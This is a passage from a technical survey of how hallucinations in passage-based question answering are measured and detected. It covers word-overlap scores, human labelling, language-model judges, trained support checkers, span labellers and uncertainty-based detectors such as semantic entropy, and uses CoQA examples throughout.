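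A guessed "yes" is still a supported answer if the passage entails it, because support doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the answer. But a match on a yes-or-no question is weak evidence that the model used the passage. A model can also score lower for giving its evidence. When the question is whether Jessica planned to have any visitors, "Yes" scores 1, while "Yes, her granddaughter Annie is coming over" has seven words, scores 0.25 and counts as a hallucination under the 0.3 rule.

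### Comparing the answer with the passage

One way to repair this is to compare the answer's words with the passage instead of the reference. Adlakha and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2023 and named it K-Precision, where K stands for the knowledge that the model receives:

K-Precision = (number of answer words that appear in the passage) / |a|.

The measure needs no reference answer, so an annotator's mistake can't affect it, and a model loses nothing for adding details from the passage. It also puts the two answers about the visitors in the right order. The first two sentences of the passage, about Jessica's rocking chair and her birthday, and the two about her visitors contain nearly all the words of the supported answer, but not "Sarah". Other answers come out badly:

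| Question | Answer | Supported? | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Jessica's granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie, and Melanie's husband Josh | yes | 0.9 |
| Who? | Annie, Melanie, Josh and Sarah | no | 0.8 |
| How many? | Three | yes | 0 |
| Did she plan to have any visitors? | Yes | yes | 0 |
| Who is Josh? | Her husband | no | 1 |

The supported answer in the first row falls short of a perfect score only because the passage has "Jessica" without the possessive. The first two rows have similar scores, and the gap between them depends on answer length. One invented name lowers the score by 0.2 in a five-word answer but by only 0.05 in a twenty-word answer, so a long answer can contain a false claim and still score high if its other words are copied from the passage.

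The last row shows a more serious weakness. K-Precision measures copying, and a model can copy the wrong words. Josh is Melanie's husband, not Jessica's, but both "her" and "husband" are in the passage. The "2014" that a model gave for the Vatican archives and "Democrat" as Ken Cuccinelli's party would both get perfect scores.

K-Precision can also give low scores to correct counts and yes-or-no answers, since the passage need not contain the word that answers the question. If neither "two" nor "three" appears in the passage, both score zero, even if one is correct. The answer "no" gets full marks whenever the word appears anywhere in the passage, whether or not the answer is right. "Yes" and "no" make up about a fifth of the answers in CoQA, so K-Precision is a poor measure for the dataset as a whole. It is more useful for long answers in which most claims are names, dates or other details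 that a model would normally copy from the passage. Checking counts and family relations requires a method that takes meaning into account.

### Human labels for 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues tested automatic labels against human ones. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered all 300 questions, for a total of 900 answers. The models had no passages to read, so they had to answer from what they had learned in training.

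An annotator compared each answer with the dataset's reference and looked up specific claims that the reference did not settle. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two annotators would have agreed on about half the answers by chance, so their 90.3 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.81. This is strong agreement, but it was measured on only a third of the answers, and the study uses the first annotator's labels for all its comparisons.

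Researchers often confuse two criteria for a hallucination, which Valjakka and colleagues write as formulas. Let R be the set of reference answers, and let R ⊨ c mean that R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c.

- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it makes any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- Under factual correctness, an answer is hallucinated if it makes any claim c for which R ⊨ not-c, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

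Under both criteria, a wrong answer is a hallucination, and so is a right answer with a false detail added. They differ on a right answer with a true detail added. If someone asks what color a clear sky is and the reference is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination under the first criterion but not under the second. The human annotators applied the second criterion.

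Word-overlap scores agreed poorly with the human labels, even though the researchers tuned each threshold on part of those labels. For the three answering models, kappa was between 0.35 and 0.47 for ROUGE-L and between 0.32 and 0.49 for BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning. ROUGE-L missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 63 of the 499 acceptable answers.

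The tuned ROUGE-L thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3, because these models wrote long answers to questions with short references, which lowers all the scores. When the reference is one word, an answer of up to 65 words passes a threshold of 0.03 if it contains that word anywhere. The rule therefore checks for little more than a shared word, which is why it missed so many hallucinations. A threshold chosen for one style of answer can be useless for another.

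The entailment model made the opposite mistake. This published Google model was trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and here it judged whether the answer followed from the reference. With the standard cutoff of 0.5, it flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable answers and had a kappa of about 0.04. This was almost inevitable, because a reference of one or two words entails very little.

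### Seven judges and two definitions

The researchers also asked seven language models to judge the answers, using two prompts. The first defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference does not support. The second counted a detail absent from the reference as a hallucination only if it is false. The table gives average kappas for the three answering models and the share of the 499 acceptable answers that each judge flagged.

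| Judge | κ, first prompt | κ, second prompt | Wrongly flagged, first prompt (%) | Wrongly flagged, second prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 76 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 51 | 12 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | 34 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 56 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 43 | 5 |

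The judgments of GPT-5.4, one of the two strongest judges, differed most between the prompts. It followed the first definition closely and flagged three quarters of the answers that the annotator had accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same definition but mostly judged as if it had received the second. GPT-5.4 was applying a different criterion from the annotator's, which might make it look like a bad judge in the first column alone.

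Llama-3-8B rarely flagged anything under the second prompt, so it flagged few acceptable answers but missed 65 percent of the hallucinations. All seven judges had passed a test of six simple cases for that prompt, so passing such a test does not show that a judge can handle ordinary answers.

The second prompt was also longer and set out the decision in steps, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers wrote a short version of the second prompt and a step-by-step version of the first, and gave all four prompts to GPT-5-mini. The two prompts that asked about facts had kappas of 0.71 and 0.74. The two that asked about support from the reference had kappas of 0.41 without steps and 0.31 with them. The improvement therefore came from the change in definition rather than the added steps.

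A further experiment tested whether extra details caused the false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, deleted words from 138 acceptable answers to leave only their core, which cut their average length from 48.4 to 15.6 words. Under the first prompt, GPT-5-mini had flagged 52.9 percent of the full answers, but it flagged only 23.2 percent of the shortened ones. Details that were not in the reference therefore caused more than half the false alarms, and the rest must have some other cause.

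### Applying the criteria to CoQA

Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to open-domain questions and note that faithfulness may be the right target when a model answers from a supplied text. CoQA is such a case, and the supplied text is the passage, not the reference answer. The first formula defines an unsupported answer if R stands for the passage together with the conversation so far, but it is much too strict if R stands for the reference answer.

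The reference answer to a question about Terry McAuliffe's opponent is "Ken Cuccinelli". One model answers "Ken Cuccinelli, a Republican", and another answers "Ken Cuccinelli, Virginia's attorney general". Both details are true, but if the passage mentions only his party, it supports only the first.

| Added detail | Faithful to the reference? | Factually correct? | Supported by the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
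| a Republican | no | yes | yes |
| Virginia's attorney general | no | yes | no (added) |

Both of these answers fail one of the study's two criteria and pass the other. A judge can tell them apart only by comparing them with the passage. The prompt that worked best for open-domain questions would therefore be wrong for CoQA, because it instructs the judge to accept true details wherever they come from.

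Factual correctness also goes wrong when the passage is mistaken. In the example of the newspaper that got Jessica's age wrong, the formula rejects the supported answer "80" because it is false, and the true answer "79" because it contradicts the reference.

The warning about extra details also applies to CoQA. A judge that sees only CoQA's reference can't check whether "a Republican" came from the passage, so it must either reject supported details or accept invented ones. The problem should be smaller for models that imitate CoQA's very short answers. In the study, the three judges that agreed best with the annotator under the second prompt disagreed with that person on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The study's kappas don't apply to CoQA, since they come from long answers by three small models to questions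 without a passage.

The researchers also recommend checking automatic labels against a small set of human labels before relying on them. For CoQA, the annotators who make that set need to read the passage and the conversation. Two annotators who saw only the reference answers could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, without checking whether the passage supports the answers they accepted.

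## Checking an answer against the passage

A person can often tell at a glance whether a passage supports an answer, but a program has to get several steps right, and a mistake in any of them can reverse the result.

### From a short answer to a verdict

The examples here are two answers about Jessica's birthday, "Three" in reply to "How many?" and "Annie, Melanie, Josh and Sarah" in reply to "Who?". A full check has five steps.

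| Step | "Three" | "Annie, Melanie, Josh and Sarah" |
|---|---|---|
| Write a full statement | Three people were going to visit Jessica. | Annie, Melanie, Josh and Sarah were going to visit Jessica. |
| Split it into claims | one claim | four claims, one for each name |
| Find the relevant sentences | the sentence about Annie and the one about Melanie and Josh | the same two sentences, neither of which mentions Sarah |
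| Decide whether they entail each claim | yes, by counting | yes for three names, no for Sarah |
| Combine the verdicts | supported | unsupported (added) |

In *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) trained a language model to write the full statement. This usually worked, but when a system answered "Mike Pence" to the question of how old the US vice president was, the model wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". Articles of the time would support that statement, even though the answer was nonsensical. CoQA makes this step harder because the statement also depends on the conversation. In the passage on the Virginia election, a program that replaces "he" with "McAuliffe" instead of "Cuccinelli" will turn the wrong answer "Democrat" into a supported statement.

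Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters when the sentence is mostly right. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a summary stating that airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". That makes four claims, two about the airlines and two about the experts. In the source, the expert rejects the excuse about labor but accepts the one about the weather, so only the claim that experts disagree about the weather fails. However, splitting can lose part of the meaning. If a model answers "Annie and Melanie" to "Who?", both names pass, but the answer also implies that nobody else is coming, which is false. Checking each name separately misses that error.

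Chen and colleagues extracted evidence by taking the sentence that contained the answer and having a model rewrite it to make sense on its own. In one case the model kept "The work" instead of naming *The Art of War*, so a reader of the evidence alone could not tell which book Sun Tzu had written. For "Three", there may be no sentence that contains the answer. A count also depends on the rest of the passage, since a fourth visitor in a later sentence would make "Three" wrong. CoQA's passages are short enough for a current model to read whole, which is usually safer than selecting sentences.

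The entailment step then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or added, though many checkers merge the last two into "unsupported". Tang and colleagues merged them because contradictions were rare in their data.

Finally, the program has to combine the verdicts on the claims. Under the definition used here, one failed claim makes the whole answer unsupported. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, instead reports the fraction of statements that the text supports, as *GSAR* (2026) explains. It would give the answer with Sarah 0.75, and a twenty-claim answer with one invented claim 0.95. Under the stricter rule, the checker's errors accumulate. If a checker correctly accepts each supported claim 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept a fully supported ten-claim answer only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Most CoQA answers make a single claim, so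 the choice between the two rules seldom matters there.

### Entailment models and question-based checks

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely the first is to entail the second, contradict it or do neither. It is trained on text pairs labeled by people. Chen and colleagues tested one on SQuAD 2.0 without training it on that dataset. The model accepted 82.5 percent of the reference answers to answerable questions and rejected 78.5 percent of another system's answers to unanswerable ones.

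A review of 300 cases in which a further-trained version of the checker disagreed with the reference labels traced 18 to the rewriting of questions or sentences and 135 to real mistakes about entailment. In 67 cases, the checker had rejected an answer that matched the reference but that the text did not support. For example, one question asked who developed the central processing unit, and the reference answer was John von Neumann. The text mentioned only that he had distributed a report on a computer called the EDVAC. A comparison with reference answers counts this rejection as an error, even though it was correct.

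Part of the researchers' own training data had the same flaw. They labeled an answer as entailed whenever it matched the reference, even if the passage didn't support it, so they must have trained the checker to accept some unsupported answers.

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compares 12 automatic measures on 11 human-labelled datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. Large entailment models were among the best, but every kind of measure performed poorly on long inputs. According to *WeCheck* (2022), the leading entailment model had 11 billion parameters and was trained on Adversarial NLI, a set of deliberately difficult text pairs. AlignScore, a smaller model from 2023, was trained on several kinds of text comparison and checks long documents in chunks.

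The other type of method that did well in that comparison uses questions to check a text. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) presents such a method for dialogue systems that answer from a supplied text. A program picks a detail in the reply, generates a question to which that detail is the answer, and has a second model answer the question from the supplied text. An entailment model then compares the two answers, so that different wordings can still match. The method needs no human labels for the replies it checks. On three datasets, its scores correlated better with human judgments than those of the other measures tested.

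For "Three people were going to visit Jessica", the generated question would be roughly "How many people were going to visit Jessica?", which is CoQA's own question with the missing words restored. For short answers, then, the method amounts to having a second model answer the same question, and if both models miscount the visitors in the same way, the wrong answer passes the check. The method is more useful for long replies, which contain details that nobody asked about.

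These are all older results. Entailment and question-based checks are now mainly of historical interest as separate systems, but newer checkers still test whether one text follows from another.

### Small models trained to check support

MiniCheck takes a document and a sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether the document supports the sentence. A score above 0.5 normally counts as supported. Human-labeled errors are scarce, so Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate much of the training data. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the claim only together, then a document containing both. Leaving out one of the two sentences produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim.

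In Jessica's story, for example, checking the claim that Josh is her son-in-law requires knowing that Melanie is her daughter and that Josh is Melanie's husband. A checker that only matches names can't detect when one of these facts is missing, but training on such pairs forces it to learn to do so.

In 2024, a model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 at checking text against a source, for one four-hundredth of the cost and without splitting sentences into claims. It was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from Adversarial NLI.

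Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared several checkers on four sets of human-labeled summaries. One checker was HHEM, a small classifier from Vectara, where much of the team works. Vectara keeps most of HHEM's training data confidential, but the data includes part of RAGTruth, a corpus of labeled model responses. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts it accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects, so random guessing scores 50.

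| Checker | Parameters | Whole summary (%) | Claim by claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 355 million | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | not public | 77.4 | 73.0 |

Splitting the summaries into claims helped the three smallest checkers but not the larger MiniCheck. GPT-4o received different prompts in the two columns, so its scores don't isolate the effect of splitting. One of the four datasets contains only articles on which earlier checkers, including HHEM, had disagreed, which lowers the averages.

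Researchers compare newer checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets with human labels. It now has 11 datasets, none of them CoQA. On 15 November 2026, the best published average was 79.5, by nimble-v4-max, a model with 27 billion parameters. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51 for their company's product, which combines the judgments of three models, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. Scores vary much more between datasets. For example, nimble-v4-max scored 90.5 on RAGTruth but only 60.4 on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions.

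A checker with good balanced accuracy can still reject many supported claims. The RAGTruth part of the benchmark contains 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepts 84.9 percent of the supported claims and rejects 90.8 percent of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.8. It makes about 1,150 correct rejections and 2,280 false ones, so two out of three rejections are wrong. Using its rejections to estimate the share of unsupported claims would give 21 percent, compared with 8 percent according to the human labels.

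If the checker's error rates are known, this bias can be corrected. Let r be the true share of unsupported claims, s the share of those that the checker rejects, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. The observed share of rejections is

o = r × s + (1 − r) × f, so r = (o − f) / (s − f).

Here r = (0.210 − 0.151) / (0.908 − 0.151) = 0.08. But s and f depend on the kind of text, and the rates from RAGTruth could be badly wrong for answers of two or three words. Using this formula on CoQA would therefore require human labels for a sample of CoQA answers.

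### Marking the unsupported words

Span labelers mark the words in an answer that the passage doesn't support. This shows which part of a long answer is wrong, which a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't. The best-known human-labeled data for this is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which contains 17,790 responses from six models on three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news and describing businesses from structured data.

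For question answering, RAGTruth uses 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries, with three retrieved text excerpts for each. Each model was told to answer only from those excerpts. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked every response, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8 percent of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8 percent of the time on which words were hallucinated.

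The annotators separated claims that contradict the source ("conflicts") from claims that add to it ("baseless" information), and labeled each as evident or subtle. They counted details missing from the source as hallucinations even if the details might be true, but gave these an extra mark for anyone who wanted a more lenient standard.

At least one hallucination appeared in 29.1 percent of the answers to questions. The rate ranged from 5 percent for GPT-4 to 52 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model. The models added unsupported claims much more often than they contradicted the passage, and hallucinations tended to come towards the end of an answer. These models date from 2023, so the rates don't describe current ones. Their answers were also far longer than those in CoQA, which left more room for added claims.

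Niu and colleagues also tested how well models detect hallucinations in the question-answering part of the corpus. GPT-4-turbo, given a prompt describing the task, flagged 90.6 percent of the answers with hallucinations, but only 33.2 percent of the answers it flagged contained one. Llama-2-13B, after training on the corpus, flagged 76.3 percent of the answers with hallucinations, and 61.6 percent of the answers it flagged contained one. The trained model did worse at locating the exact words. It marked 60.8 percent of the unsupported text, measured in characters, and 55.8 percent of the text it marked was unsupported.

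*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) uses labels from GPT-4o because human labels are expensive. Its dataset, PsiloQA, has about 64,000 training examples in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and 24 other models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then marked the words in their answers that were inconsistent with the passage and its own answer. The labeling cost about $535.

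The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of marks by dividing the number of characters marked in both by the number marked in either. If a person marks "Sarah" and a checker marks "and Sarah", the overlap is 5/9, or 56 percent. On a small sample of 100 English examples, three human annotators had an average overlap of 76.8 percent with one another, and GPT-4o had an overlap of 71.0 percent with their combined marks, which is good agreement.

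A model with 307 million parameters, trained on PsiloQA, reached an overlap of 70.7 percent on PsiloQA's English test set, compared with 40.0 percent for a much larger model given three examples. But the test labels also come from GPT-4o, so this partly measures how well the small model learned to label answers as GPT-4o does. On the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark with human labels, the overlap was 58.5 percent after training on PsiloQA and 40.3 percent after training on RAGTruth's question-answering data. PsiloQA's answers come from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, which may explain part of its advantage.

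PsiloQA has a more basic limitation when used for CoQA. The models that generated its answers were not given the passage, so their errors come from answering from memory rather than from misreading. A checker trained on PsiloQA therefore gets few examples of errors like the answer "2014" about the Vatican archives.

### Language models as judges of support

A general language model can also do the whole check in one step. It takes the passage, the question, the answer and instructions on what counts as support, and returns a verdict, perhaps with an explanation. It needs no training for the task, though the wording of the instructions matters. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a "decision model", which chooses from fixed answers and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. On RAGTruth, Jev gave a randomly chosen bad response a higher risk than a randomly chosen good one 88.0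 percent of the time with a question specifically about faithfulness, and 78.8 percent with a generic one.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also mislead a judge. In a multi-turn version of RAGTruth, a model took back a made-up detail it had adopted in an earlier turn, so its latest answer was labeled "no hallucination". Jev still gave a probability of 0.61 to 0.78 that something was wrong, apparently because the prompt could be read as covering the earlier turn too. A judge for CoQA would need instructions to grade only the latest answer.

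In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five decision models on 2,675 RAGTruth responses from all three tasks. The best decision model, from Perplexity, had a balanced accuracy of 82.66 percent and gpt-6-sol had 82.65. Their errors were almost opposite:

| Judge | Hallucinations missed (%) | Good responses flagged (%) | Cost of the whole test |
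|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5 | 3.2 | $0.09 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9 | 28.8 | $10.97 |

The first would suit someone who wants few false alarms, and the second someone who can review every flag and wants to miss as few errors as possible. Grading the same answers with each would give very different hallucination rates, even though the two would tie on a leaderboard. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. The researchers also asked it for a verdict without an explanation, so the result doesn't show how well it would do with more reasoning.

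FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the judge examples of human grading before it assesses a new response. The examples are other models' responses to the same source, with the unsupported parts marked by human annotators. For Jessica's story, they might include "her daughter and son-in-law", which annotators had accepted, and "Sarah", which they had rejected. The judge would then grade a new answer about the visitors.

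Tamber and colleagues tested whether labeled examples help a model judge summaries, using FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each of 75 articles. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini nine labeled summaries of an article and had it grade the tenth. Its balanced accuracy was 84.0 percent, while no method without such examples exceeded 68.8 percent. On RAGTruth's question-answering data the gain was smaller, from 81.6 to 85.4 percent. The examples show the judge which standard the annotators applied. They may also reveal the correct label, because different models often make the same mistake about the same text, and the judge can then copy the label from an example.

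The method only works for passages that already have labeled answers. CoQA's development set has four human answers to every question, which could serve as accepted examples, but no one has labeled whether the passage supports them, and the set has no rejected answers. Someone would have to collect and label wrong answers for each passage, which is feasible for a fixed test but not for a system that has to check answers about new documents.

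### How much inference counts as support

All these measurements assume that the human labels are right, and the labels depend on how much a reader may infer. Reddy and colleagues report that 27.2 percent of CoQA questions require common sense, and many of the hard cases are among them. One of these questions asks whether a character was "loud and boisterous", and the rationale is "he dropped his feet with the lithe softness of a cat". Most readers would answer "No", but a man can walk softly and still be loud, so the sentence does not strictly entail that answer.

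Below are four cases from CoQA and the guess about Annie's mother. An answer meets the strict standard only if it must be true given the words of the passage. The reasonable standard also allows what nearly every attentive reader would take the passage to mean.

| Question | Answer | Evidence | Strict | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it played outside? | No | AFL is a league for indoor football | supported | supported |
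| Was he loud and boisterous? | No | he moved as softly as a cat | added | supported |
| Is MedlinePlus optimized for mobile? | Yes | there is "also a site" optimized for mobile devices | added | supported |
| How long did it take to get to the fire? | Until supper time! | when they arrived, it was "almost supper time" | contradicting | supported |
| Is Melanie Annie's mother? | Yes | both are related to Jessica | added | added |

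Three of the five labels change with the standard, and the answer about supper time goes from contradicting to supported. If a strict checker rejected half of the answers in the 27.2 percent group, it would flag about 14 percent of CoQA's human answers as hallucinations. If a study using that checker reported a 15 percent hallucination rate for a model, most of that rate would come from how the study defined hallucination.

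There are good arguments for being strict. *TRUE* excludes outside knowledge because people disagree about what is true in the world, while the text is the same for everyone. RAGTruth counts even inferred details and commonly observed norms as subtle baseless information. Niu and colleagues note that models often get facts wrong when they add them from memory, so developers usually instruct them not to. A plausible guess can also do harm when the passage is a contract or a medical report.

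But a strict checker also rejects answers that its users would accept. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents read a sample of 30 errors on a set of Wikipedia claims, without a human check. They found that GauntletScore's own mistakes came mostly from strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or refusing a claim over a trivial missing detail. They also note that such false alarms waste an expert's time and teach people to ignore the checker.

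Reasonable inference is harder to define, and labels for it are less reliable. FaithBench has one category for "benign" additions, which are absent from the article but agree with world knowledge, and another for "questionable" ones. Its annotators agreed less on these two categories than on clear errors. FaithJudge's score of 84.0 percent excludes both categories. It flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. If all of these summaries count as unsupported, the same verdicts give a balanced accuracy of 79.4 percent, calculated from the published totals.

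"Benign" also combines two kinds of knowledge that should be separate. To follow the text, readers need to know that someone who moves like a cat is being quiet, but not that Ken Cuccinelli was Virginia's attorney general. For CoQA, a sensible rule would allow the first kind and exclude the second. It would also require the inference to be strong enough that readers would feel misled if the next sentence denied it. For example, readers would be surprised to see "He was the loudest man in the room" after the sentence about moving like a cat, but they would not be surprised to see "Annie's mother, Melanie's sister, was away."

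People will still apply this rule differently. The human F1 score on CoQA was 91.7 for questions that share a word with the rationale and 84.2 for those that need common sense, although part of that gap may come from wording. A study can handle this disagreement by having annotators label each answer under both standards and reporting both rates. If two models change rank between the standards, they differ in how much they infer, and collecting more data won't settle which one hallucinates less.

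### CoQA's rationales as evidence

Rationales seem to solve the problem of finding the relevant sentences, since a person has already marked them for every answered question. A checker could compare the model's answer with the rationale instead of the whole passage, and a reviewer could confirm the result in seconds. Rationales also make it easy to find bad reference answers. If neither the rationale nor the rest of the passage supports the reference answer, as with the "evolutionist" anthropological association, that answer needs correcting.

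However, a rationale alone is often not enough to check an answer. The one for Jessica's age is "she was turning 80", which doesn't identify "she". For "Which of them is winning?", the annotator marked a sentence saying that McAuliffe hadn't trailed in a poll since May, which leaves open a tie. The passage is much clearer, because it says that the race is close to a foregone conclusion and that Cuccinelli is expected to concede. A strict checker could reject "Terry McAuliffe" on the rationale and accept it on the passage.

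The annotator also chose the rationale to support one answer. A model may give a different answer that another sentence supports, and a checker limited to the rationale would wrongly reject it. The checker would also miss a later sentence that corrects or qualifies the marked one. When the reference answer is "unknown", there is no rationale, because no span can show that a fact is missing. To check an invented age for Annie, a checker has to read the whole passage and confirm that it doesn't give her age.

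## Predicting bad answers from the model's own uncertainty

A detector predicts whether an answer is bad from signals the answering model produces, such as its token probabilities, its other answers to the same question, or its internal activations. A checker instead compares the answer with the passage to determine whether it follows. A model that has found Jessica's age in the passage should give "80" nearly all the probability, while a model that is guessing should spread it over several ages. The passage affects these signals because the model read it before answering, but most detectors don't take it as input.

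To test a detector, researchers need thousands of answers labeled right or wrong. CoQA makes these labels easy to produce because its answers are short and a program can compare the model's answer to each question with a reference answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used CoQA to test questions with a passage and TriviaQA to test questions without one. Many others have since used the same data. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs existing detectors on the same set of answers, lists CoQA among the original test data for six of its 17 detector variants.

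### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to measure a model's uncertainty about meaning and ignore differences in wording. For example, a model that splits its probability between "80" and "eighty" is not uncertain about Jessica's age.

A program first samples several answers to the same question, ten in the experiments, and then groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if an entailment model classifies each as entailing the other. The program puts the question before each answer when comparing them, because an answer such as "80" is unclear on its own. On a hand-labeled sample from CoQA, the entailment model was correct 95.5 percent of the time.

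The program then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy,

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers with meaning c. Entropy is 0 when a single meaning has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings.

The researchers illustrate this with the question of what the capital of France is:

| Answers and their probabilities | Probabilities of the meanings | Entropy of the wordings | Entropy of the meanings |
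|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the second row, "Paris" and "It's Paris" have the same meaning, so their probabilities are added to give 0.9. The entropy over meanings is then −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. Ordinary entropy gives both rows the same score, even though the model assigns most of the probability in the second row to one meaning.

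With a real model, the entropy has to be estimated, because only the meanings that appear in the samples are known. The formula in the paper averages −ln p(c) over the groups and counts each group once, however likely it is. For the two rows above, the averages would be 1.30 and 1.20, which are much closer together than the entropies in the table, 0.94 and 0.33. The estimate can still rank questions by uncertainty, which is all that the usual tests require.

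Kuhn and colleagues ran OPT-30B, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions from the CoQA development set, without further training. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3, and 82.3 percent of the answers passed. "Correct" in their result therefore means matching the reference, and the result is subject to all the faults of that threshold.

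The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on CoQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA, where only 50.6 percent of the answers were correct.

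A detector with an AUROC of 0.77 can still raise many false alarms. At about this level, it might catch 60 percent of the wrong answers while flagging 20 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 177 wrong and 823 right, it would flag about 106 wrong answers and 165 right ones. Most of its warnings would be mistaken because right answers are so much more common.

The method struggles when the model's answer is wrong but its samples all have the same meaning. On CoQA, the ten samples had an average of 1.27 distinct meanings when the answer was correct and 1.77 when it was wrong. Samples that disagree have at least two meanings, so an average of 1.77 means that all ten agreed for at least 23 percent of the wrong answers. Counting meanings can't distinguish these from correct answers whose samples also agree, and the count alone had an AUROC of only 0.66. Semantic entropy probably did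 better because it also uses the samples' probabilities.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since OPT-30B is far weaker than current models. The method itself is still a standard baseline.

### Answer probability

The cheapest detectors use only the probabilities of the answer the model actually gave. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability of token t. For an answer of one token, this is simply 1/p. If "80" has a probability of 0.95, its perplexity is 1.05, and if "79" has a probability of 0.02, its perplexity is 50. Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from looking risky just because they multiply more probabilities together.

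Perplexity can be computed from a single answer, but it can be high because the wording is unusual rather than because the claim is doubtful. Length-normalized entropy averages the same kind of score over several sampled answers, without grouping them by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues found that dividing by length made a large difference on CoQA but none on TriviaQA, where reference answers are nearly always very short.

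In a test on four datasets including CoQA, Li and colleagues needed 4.5 seconds to compute perplexity for up to 100 answers and 444 seconds to compute semantic entropy. Nearly all the extra time went into generating five more answers to each question.

### Agreement among samples

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, measured the similarity between a model's answers to the same question. A simple version divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Another uses the probability from an entailment model.

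Grouping answers by meaning assumes that two answers either agree or don't. Lin and colleagues point out that if someone asks which city had Zeus as its patron, "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. Their alternative treats the answers as points in a network, with similarities as the strengths of the links. From the eigenvalues λₖ of a matrix describing this network, its normalized Laplacian, they compute

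U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ),

which works like a count of meanings that can take fractional values. For two answers with similarity s, it comes to 1 + (1 − s)/(1 + s). Identical answers count as 1 meaning and unrelated answers as 2, while a similarity of 0.5 gives 1.33.

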